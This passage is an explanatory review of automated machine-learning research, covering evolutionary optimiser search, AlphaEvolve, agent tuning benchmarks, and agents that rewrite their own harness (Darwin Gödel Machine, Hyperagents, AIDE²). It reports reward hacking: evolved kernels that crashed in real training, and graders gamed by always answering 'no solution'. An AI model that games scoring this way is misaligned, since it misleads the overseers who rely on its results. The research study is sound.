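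Many of the original puzzles were faulty. Xu and colleagues found that about half the boards in one sliding-tile puzzle had no solution, so a model could get about half the marks by always answering "no solution". For magic squares, the grading program rejected almost half of its own reference answers. The researchers corrected these errors by hand before the main experiments. Population-based training selects for whatever the graders reward, so with the original puzzles it could have filled the population with models that answer "no solution" every time.

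A population trained this way is also no better at tuning than its ancestors were, because the rules for copying and changing settings stay the same however capable the networks become. In PBT by itself, people design the improvement process and the networks take no part in running it. Xu and colleagues tried letting a language-model agent decide what to copy and change instead of using fixed rules. In their preliminary experiments, the results were fragile and depended heavily on which agent they used and how they prompted it.

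## Evolving the training code, with language models proposing the changes

Population-based training can change a learning rate but not the update rule that uses it. To change that rule, a search has to edit the training code, and random edits often break the program.

### From empty programs to Lion

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tested what random edits alone could produce. The search began with empty programs and a set of basic mathematical operations. It changed programs at random, scored them on small learning tasks and copied the best. In the first experiments, a "teacher" network with random weights supplied the right answers, and evolution produced a neural network that learns by gradient descent. When the population started from an existing algorithm instead, evolution adapted it to the task. It added a falling learning rate when the task required faster learning. It also added something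 like dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, when there was a risk of memorising the examples.

Evolution found gradient descent even though nobody had built it into the search, which is a remarkable result. But it only rediscovered a method that people had been using to train networks for decades.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), from researchers at Google and UCLA, describes an attempt to find a better optimiser than developers already had. The optimiser is the part of the training code that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Developers usually use Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses the second to scale the first. A weight whose gradient keeps changing direction therefore moves less.

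This search relied much more on existing knowledge. As *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains, it combined evolution with a warm start, meaning that the first programs already worked. It also restarted periodically, discarded faulty code early, put promising programs through further rounds of tests and simplified the results. The winner was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". For a weight w with gradient g, *Grams* (2024) gives its rule as

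u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g)

new w = w − ηu

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

where m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how much the past counts. The sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the blended gradient is 0.002 for one weight and −5 for another, Lion lowers the first and raises the second by exactly the same amount. It needs only one running average per weight, which saves about four gigabytes on a model with a billion weights if each average takes four bytes.

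In its designers' tests, Lion needed up to 2.3 times less computation than Adam to train image-generating diffusion models. On language models it performed similarly to Adam or better, and in some settings the improvement was small or not statistically significant. Google adopted Lion for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based updates, but its training runs lasted only 500 steps, which may have favoured rules that suit short runs.

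People have kept designing optimisers too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, by Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), compared two human designs, SOAP and Muon, with AdamW on models with billions of weights and trillions of fragments of text. Both consistently beat AdamW, but the size of such gains is uncertain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimisers and found speed-ups very different from the published ones. Muon's reported advantage over AdamW ranged from 1.1 to 2 times, and one of the comparisons that gave a factor of two used an unusually low learning rate for AdamW.

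The ranking can also depend on whether "faster" means using less data or less running time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which used small models on a single chip, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. AdamW was ahead on language when measured by running time, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the training time. Lion's best figure comes from its designers' own tests on diffusion models, so it is weak evidence that evolution is better than people at designing optimisers.

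### A language model in place of random edits

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, which replaced random edits with edits by a language model. Its successor is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a scoring program. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

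1. Draw a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and any background the engineer has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. Ask a language model for changes, which it gives as passages of code to find and new passages to put in their place.
4. Apply the changes and score the child, starting with easy tests so that bad programs drop out early.
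5. Add the child and its scores to the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which the language model introduces variation and the scoring program measures fitness. The loop also allows a kind of recombination, since the model receives several programs at once and can combine their ideas.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from the language model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of proposals. Because it needs so few, it can use about 100 hours of computing to score each one. FunSearch did not benefit from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve works better with stronger ones.

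Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts of it removed. On two mathematical problems, the results were worse without evolution, when the model had to keep improving the same initial program. Using only a small language model also gave worse results on the one problem where they tried it. So both selection and the quality of the proposals mattered. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, a small step towards agents that edit their own harness, and the results were worse without this ability too.

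### One per cent of Gemini's training time

AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes, and one of its projects made Gemini itself cheaper to train. The project changed a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large grids of numbers by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and on the chip, and experts had written rules for choosing it.

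Novikov and colleagues collected the shapes that occurred in practice, used half of them to score variants and held out the other half for testing. The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that.

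The saving in engineering time was larger. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) described the engineering time as weeks. A full comparison would also count the time people spent setting up the search. Still, evolution beat experts here at a real task, on a held-out test, in less calendar time.

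Other results helped Google's AI work less directly. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and changes to an attention kernel used to run finished models made it 32% faster. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in a circuit for a future chip, but Google's ordinary design software independently found the same problem.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Klarna's gain may be larger than the 1% for Gemini because Google's engineers had probably already removed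 most of the easy inefficiencies. Google DeepMind chose which successes to report, so these examples can't show how often the method fails.

### Searching for a better training recipe

A better training recipe, meaning the training code and settings together, can change what the model learns, while a faster kernel performs the same training for less money. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, defines a continually self-improving AI as one that can improve itself better than its developers can improve it.

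*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the joint work behind Yang's test of automated algorithm design. Language models propose ideas in plain English and turn each one into code. An automatic system then runs the code on GPUs and returns the score. In the second generation, half of the new ideas combine the strengths of earlier successes, and the other half must differ from earlier ideas. The share that builds on successes grows over time.

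The researchers tested the search on two tasks. The first was to improve a post-training program that uses GRPO to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion weights. The second was to improve the pre-training code for a model with 124 million weights. Pre-training is the main stage in which a model learns from text.

| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach a set loss |
|---|---|---|
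| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

In post-training, the search competed against students in a Stanford course on language models, who had the same limit on training time. It beat the best student by 0.6 points. But a lead this small could be luck, because the search tried 500 ideas per language model and measured its best result on the same questions it used to select ideas. The winning recipe came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which found that the program worked better without two of GRPO's standard components and then tuned the settings.

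In pre-training, the competition was the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The search made the starting code 1.8 times as fast, while people had made it 17 times as fast by December 2025. People had worked for much longer and built on one another's records, whereas the search ran for only ten generations. The search also optimized for the lowest loss after 25 minutes of training instead of for speed directly, and the researchers timed only the winner. We therefore can't infer from these results whether people or the search improve the code faster per day, but the results do show that the search missed most of the possible improvement.

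When GPT-5 proposed the same number of ideas without seeing earlier results, its best idea was clearly worse than the best from the evolutionary search, so evolution's advantage did not come only from trying many ideas. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose higher-scoring ideas. This raised the average score but not the best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas. In the evolutionary search, Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding improvements in later generations, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well get further.

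Yang argues that the thesis's systems meet its definition of self-improvement, but by brute force, with quantity making up for lower quality. Yang writes that the search "does not yet discover fundamentally new methods". It is hard to accept that the systems meet the definition in pre-training, where the best human code was more than nine times as fast as the search's. Yang also notes that the experiments didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models.

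Later work has applied this kind of loop to more realistic training. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), each trial is a full post-training run of a model with 30 billion weights, and the system edits both the code and the data. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that research post-training methods on their own. Their best model improves as they spend more time and money, but the gains shrink.

### Autoresearch and ordinary tuning

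Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a public project from 2026, is a minimal version of this idea. An agent edits one file of training code for a language model with about 50 million weights, trains the model for five minutes, checks the loss and tries another edit. In fewer than 100 trials on one GPU, the agent lowered the loss to about 0.978 bits per byte.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared this approach with standard tuning programs in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They extracted 14 settings from the training file, gave every method 24 hours of GPU time and repeated each experiment three times. One of the standard programs, CMA-ES, is itself an evolution strategy that also learns from the scores which settings to change together. Another, TPE, builds a statistical model of which settings tend to do well.

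| Method | What it could change | Average best loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen, 27 billion weights | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen, 27 billion weights | Any of the code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

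After a day, Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the whole training program, had effectively tied with TPE, a standard tuner that adjusted only 14 settings. The comparison favored the language models in one respect, because the time budget didn't include the time they took to produce their proposals. But the tuners also benefited from human knowledge, because people had chosen sensible ranges for the 14 settings.

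Language models were poor at choosing numerical settings. When Qwen could change only the settings, it did worse than random search because it kept trying small variations within a narrow range. Some other methods based on Qwen ran out of memory in about half of their trials, as random search did, even though the model was shown which earlier trials had failed. CMA-ES, which keeps statistics from earlier trials, avoided most of these failures. In the best method in the table, CMA-ES ran the search and, on 30% of the trials, passed its statistics to Claude, which could replace CMA-ES's proposal.

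Some of the apparent skill of language models at tuning comes from their starting point. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), a language model seemed to find good settings quickly for models that learn from tables of data, but only because its search began with a good default configuration. Its own proposals brought no measurable gain on held-out data. When standard search started from the same default, it matched the language model within a few trials and then overtook it.

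### Whether agents change how the model learns

An agent that ties with a tuning program may only be tuning too, even though it is free to do more. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, August 2026) provides a way to check. It uses ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm or a related procedure, such as removing weights from a finished model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the code. It can test ideas on a substitute measure that takes less compute, but it never sees the final score. The researchers then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours.

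Results on all ten tasks are scored on the same scale, where 0 is a useless model, 0.1 is the project's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect score. Six AI systems, most of them tested at several levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts in total. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the code it started from, or nothing usable.

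Chi and colleagues had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 kept the learning procedure and changed other things, such as how long training lasted, the hyperparameters or which saved model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through a new objective, a different rule for updating the weights, new feedback or different data. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

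This difference doesn't prove that changing the algorithm would help a given agent, since the stronger systems changed it more often. One task also accounts for much of the gap. Several agents got a perfect score on it by replacing reinforcement learning with imitation of correct moves they had computed. Without that task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128.

Agents changed the algorithm far more often when they reasoned for longer. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. So these agents can redesign a learning algorithm, and whether they try depends partly on reasoning effort, which developers control.

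The benchmark measures single attempts, but selection could keep the best of many. If a developer had kept only the best of the 29 attempts at each task, the average score would have been 0.34, about twice that of a typical attempt. This overstates what selection would achieve in practice, because it uses the final score to choose the winner. The attempts also came from systems of very different strength. But the result suggests that attempts vary widely enough in quality for selection to help, unlike in the architecture searches, where even random designs were nearly as good as the best.

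Chi and colleagues found that an agent often fails to improve on an algorithm in four hours. They did not ask human experts to attempt the same tasks, so their results don't show whether an engineer would do better in the same time.

### How much the language model already knows

AutoML-Zero had to discover gradient descent, whereas a language model has already learned about it from its training text, along with Adam, dropout and thousands of other techniques. This accounts for much of the speed of the newer systems. Novikov and colleagues explain that earlier evolutionary programs needed handwritten rules for changing code, which AlphaEvolve replaces with the language model's "world knowledge". For instance, while searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, an improvement published years earlier, among other changes.

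This knowledge also makes far more of the variants usable. In the pre-training experiments of Si and colleagues, when the two Claude models each wrote the code for their own ideas, over 90% of the ideas ran and returned a valid score. In Primer's search space, most random programs soon became unstable. The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit, but a search that can use most of its variants has a large advantage over one that must discard most of them.

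The scores supplied little information. Si and colleagues tried 800 ideas in each pre-training search, and a complete ranking of those ideas holds only about 800 bytes, as much as a short paragraph of text. The exact scores and error messages add somewhat more, but most of the information in a working training program must have come from the starting code and the language model.

Many of the ideas also resemble published work. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, proposed adding a step before every attention layer that mixes each fragment of text with the previous two or three. Yang notes that this resembles a design Allen-Zhu published in 2025, and it also resembles the change that evolution found in Primer in 2021. The model had no access to a search engine, so it either remembered a similar idea or worked it out again. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial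 Training Recipes* (2026), agents working without human help during the search improved three public recipes by applying known techniques.

These results matter even if the ideas came from published work. Engineers also get most of their ideas from other people, and a technique that nobody has tried on a particular model can improve it a lot. An AI that tests hundreds of published ideas in a few days may well improve a recipe faster than a team that has time for ten. But engineers can read the same papers, and the supply of good untested ideas is limited. If a search mostly draws on that supply, it should progress quickly at first and then slow down, as two of the three language models did in the experiments of Si and colleagues. This pattern doesn't prove that the models mostly relied on published ideas, because they would also slow down if they were bad at using earlier results.

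Better language models improve the search. When free to edit any of the code in autoresearch, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights made no measurable progress from the starting loss of 0.991, while the version with 27 billion weights reached 0.9814 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. That gain came from the models' developers, because Alibaba and Anthropic had trained the stronger models by gradient descent, and nothing the agents discovered in autoresearch was used to improve those models.

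## Agents that rewrite their own code

In nearly all the searches described so far, including autoresearch, one program proposes changes to another. An agent that edits its own harness proposes changes to itself. A harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can rewrite the prompts, tools and routines it runs on. If the rewrite makes it a better programmer, its next rewrite may be better too. Harness edits also take little compute to test, because testing them doesn't require training a model.

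### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites part of itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test of each rewrite and uses a population of programs instead of one.

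Their system starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or replaces whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system keeps its agents in an archive and picks one at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children. An agent with half the score of another but a quarter of the children is about twice as likely to be picked. Every agent has some chance.
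2. **Diagnose.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it usually gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Return to the archive.** The child joins the archive unless it fails to run or can no longer edit code. Agents with low scores stay in.

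Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot experiment also shows how selection inflates a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to choose it but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The 50% score on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used for selection, so it may be somewhat too high.

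Much of the improvement was real, however. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The evolved harness also worked with other language models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

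The evolved agents could view particular lines of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best one.

Two controls each removed one part of the method. In the first, the starting agent, not its improved descendants, wrote all the edits. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. This control had the same archive and the same kind of tests, so the result is evidence that better agents made better edits. In the second, each new agent replaced the previous one, and a single bad edit held back every later agent. The archive protects against this. It also keeps agents that a stricter selection rule would discard, such as two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent that had scored below their own parents.

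The results were respectable compared with human work. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On Polyglot, it scored far higher than Aider, a coding agent whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year. But the best agent fell short of the top closed-source agents on SWE-bench, and a single run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues had also deliberately started with a simple agent, which left many easy improvements to find.

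The agents could not change the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their language model, but they did not try this because training is expensive.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that scores well on programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the score that guided the search for each agent in a finished search with the best score any of its descendants later reached. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

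They instead judge an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade's score is the share of tests its members passed, taken together. Suppose one agent passes six of ten tests and its two children pass five and four, while another passes four and its children pass seven and eight. The first agent has the higher score, but its clade passed 15 of 30 tests, compared with 19 of 30 for the second. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore tend to breed from the second.

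This is close to Harris's lineage exponent, a program's capacity to produce successful descendants. The clade's score correlated much better with later success, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the comparison wouldn't be circular.

The new system also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a poor agent early. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. Each method could make up to 800 task attempts.

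| Method | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The saving in processor time is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

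Wang and colleagues then ran a larger search on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, the agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%, beating every human-designed agent on the public leaderboard that used the same model. They also tested it on 207 held-out tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not in SWE-bench Verified. The evolved agent solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human design. The evolved agent therefore beat SWE-agent by one task, which supports the paper's description of the result as "human-level" but doesn't show that evolution did better than people.

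*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a kind of recombination. When an agent fails a task, the system can show it how an agent from another lineage attempted the same task, and the failing agent then edits its own code. No code passes directly between them. A Qwen model with 35 billion weights improved its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% with no change to its weights. The search had already used Polyglot, so this is not a clean held-out result, but the size of the gain shows how much a harness can matter.

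### Making the editing procedure editable

Programming is a special case because improving a harness is itself a programming task. Selection for other skills may not make an agent better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a fixed procedure, written by people for coding agents, to turn test logs into instructions for the next edit.

Jenny Zhang, first author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, and a partly new team addressed both problems in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They put two agents into one program: a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of that program, it can also rewrite itself.

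On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original system, and their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The researchers also tried two tasks that differ more from self-editing: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs.

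| System | Predicting paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero on the paper decisions only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would get half of the decisions right on average, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. The lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. But hyperagents reached this level without anyone adapting them to each task, which saved human work.

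Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They gave hyperagents from the finished runs a new task, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent, without changing itself. The original meta agent's median gain was zero. The evolved hyperagents gained 0.630, and an evolved meta agent paired with the original task agent gained 0.620. So nearly all the benefit came from the improved editing procedure, which now included keeping notes on what worked and tracking scores over time.

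This is the strongest evidence so far that evolution can improve an agent's ability to improve agents. But the advantage shrank in a longer test. When both kinds of hyperagent could keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The original meta agent was also very simple, so it was easy to beat.

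Parent selection and testing remained fixed in these experiments. *FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent control of more of the search, including which tasks to test, how often to repeat a test, which variants to pursue and when to stop. People still set the goal, the scoring rules and the resource limits. When the agent had only a short set of handwritten instructions, this control raised scores by at most 1.1 points. After the system had evolved the instructions, the gains on fresh agents ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 points, so the agents had to learn how to use the control.

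Kong and colleagues also independently tested hyperagents, which scored 1.6 to 11.1 points higher than the starting agent on four held-out benchmarks. FREEEvolve did better than hyperagents on three of the four and tied on the other. But the researchers ran each search only once, so they could not tell how much of the difference between methods was luck.

### Eight days against two years

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Dhruv Srikanth and four colleagues at the company Weco, gives the most direct comparison between a loop of this kind and human engineers. Weco's engineers had spent two years developing a research agent that the company uses in production. The researchers built a system called AIDE² to test whether an automated search could produce a better one.

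AIDE² has the two loops described earlier. The inner loop works on research tasks, and the outer loop rewrites the research agent. The first research agent was a cut-down version of AIDE, an older Weco design. That agent writes a program, repairs it if it fails, tries to improve it, and always builds on the highest-scoring program so far. An agent's grade is its average private score on tasks from three areas: training machine-learning models, designing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

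In eight days without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the engineers' agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The final agent searches differently from the initial one. It divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and usually favours those that have worked well while still trying the others. Every five steps, it takes the best program so far and tries a different strategy on it, so it can abandon a strategy that has stopped producing improvements without losing the progress already made.

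It also replaced the full history of earlier attempts in each prompt with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were about seven times shorter than the starting agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Each agent had a fixed budget in dollars, so it could make more attempts with shorter prompts.

Other changes had no effect, as with some of the changes in Primer. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed the choice.

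The outer loop also tried and rejected some standard evolutionary methods. One proposal gave the inner agent several separate populations that exchanged members and recombined, which lowered the grade by 0.021. The loop never kept a proposal to combine the answers of several model calls, because the extra calls used money that could have paid for more attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested four agents on benchmarks that were not used in selection. ALE-Bench uses optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses machine-learning research projects. In the task based on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the core of a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

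| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Engineers' agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

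The final agent clearly improved on its starting point, so the loop had not merely overfitted to its own tests. Its lead over the engineers' agent is less consistent. It clearly won on ALE-Bench, but the engineers' agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the cut-down starting agent. The two effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench was about one standard error. The large gap on WeatherBench 2 comes from a single task that each agent attempted three times. Both evolved agents found much the same good solution every time, while the engineers' agent found a comparable one at most once.

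The evolved agents were also less prone to reward hacking, although the outer loop had not selected against it. Srikanth and colleagues asked each agent to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then put the results into real training code. They counted a case as reward hacking if a program that ran faster in isolation crashed in training or lost more than half of its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, while the engineers' agent had a rate of 39%. The difference between the final agent and the engineers' agent is only about three of the 38 cases, but the fall from 55% is substantial.

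### How fair the race was

The loop had a head start on the engineers, so comparing its eight days with their two years, a factor of about 90, overstates how much faster it was. It began with a working design that people had created. They had removed the parts specialised for machine learning but kept the basic method of search.

The engineers' agent also wrote every revision in the eight-day run, so the loop benefited from the two years of work it was competing against. The loop also used Claude Opus 4.7, which was unavailable to the engineers for most of those two years because Anthropic released it in April 2026. A fairer comparison would give a team of engineers the same eight days, starting agent, language models and tests.

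Each accepted rewrite became the agent that the next step edited, but the improved agents did none of the editing, so the run was not recursive self-improvement in the full sense. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an improved agent could write the next change.

The two sides also had different aims. A production agent has to work with a company's existing features and infrastructure. Srikanth and colleagues say the evolved agents are complex and hard to interpret, which could make them harder to deploy.

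The loop selected agents that got good results on a fixed budget. Three of the held-out benchmarks also limited spending, to $5 or $15 per run, which favours an agent with short prompts. FML-Bench limited the number of steps instead, and there the final agent had almost no lead over the engineers' agent. One benchmark isn't enough to be sure, but the pattern suggests that some of the evolved agent's advantage came from using its budget efficiently.

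Luck affected the results too. The researchers treat differences in grade of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, and the seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by only 0.011 on average. Two further runs accepted just two and four rewrites. The final agent had also repaired a scoring script that failed every test case if one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but some of the rise in the grade may reflect better scoring rather than better research. Neither problem explains away the held-out gains over the starting agent.

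Only the harness changed, and how much this helped depended on the model and the task. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, the final agent scored 1,858 using the cheap Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1,796 using Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5. Improving the harness therefore raised the score more than switching to a stronger model did. But on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 was the strongest model, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results. Stronger models may need less help from the harness on some tasks, in which case this kind of self-improvement would benefit them less.

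Weco also has a commercial interest in the result. According to AI Engineer, the company offers a research agent to engineers and raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. It ran the contest, supplied both competitors and benefits if customers believe that research agents work well. But the loser was its own production agent, and the paper reports ties and inconclusive results as well as wins. That agent was also a reasonable opponent, since it scored above six agents from other projects and from Weco's own earlier work on FML-Bench, though the gaps between the best agents were small.

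### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether an evolved agent was better than the engineers' agent at running the outer loop. This check, which they call the ignition test, directly measures whether the improved agent is better at making improvements.

The agent from step 47 was the starting point for six attempts at improvement, each lasting 50 steps. That agent proposed the rewrites in three of the runs, and the engineers' agent proposed them in the other three. Everything else was the same. The average final grade was 0.780 when the evolved agent proposed the rewrites and 0.782 when the engineers' agent did.

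The evolved agent got close to its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps compared with about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had only three runs for each agent, and they say a decisive version would be too expensive. The result still suggests that the evolved agent was not much worse at the job, so the loop could probably continue without the engineers' agent.

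The near tie is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is a poor guide to its capacity for improvement. AIDE² had selected agents for how well they did research tasks on a small budget with a cheap model. Only one of its three groups of tasks involved improving harnesses, and it did not select for how well an agent ran the outer loop. The same language model also wrote the proposals on both sides of the test, and the model may affect their quality more than the harness does.

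### How far the gains carry over

An agent that edits its own harness usually gets better at new tasks of the kind it practised on. In *Self-Harness* (2026), held-out scores rose for all three language models on all three benchmarks. The gains varied widely. GLM-5's score rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld, which tests the use of apps, but only from 48.5% to 50.0% on SWE-bench.

Gains on less similar tasks are harder to get. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far gains extend by having agents practise on one of six computer games and then changing the test. It compared hyperagents with ACE, which keeps a growing book of advice for the agent, and AHE, which revises prompts, tools and other parts of the harness. Most of the comparisons covered 18 cases, one for each combination of system and game.

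| What the agents were tested on | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|
| Tasks they had already met | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks in the same game, equally hard | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main skill (hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

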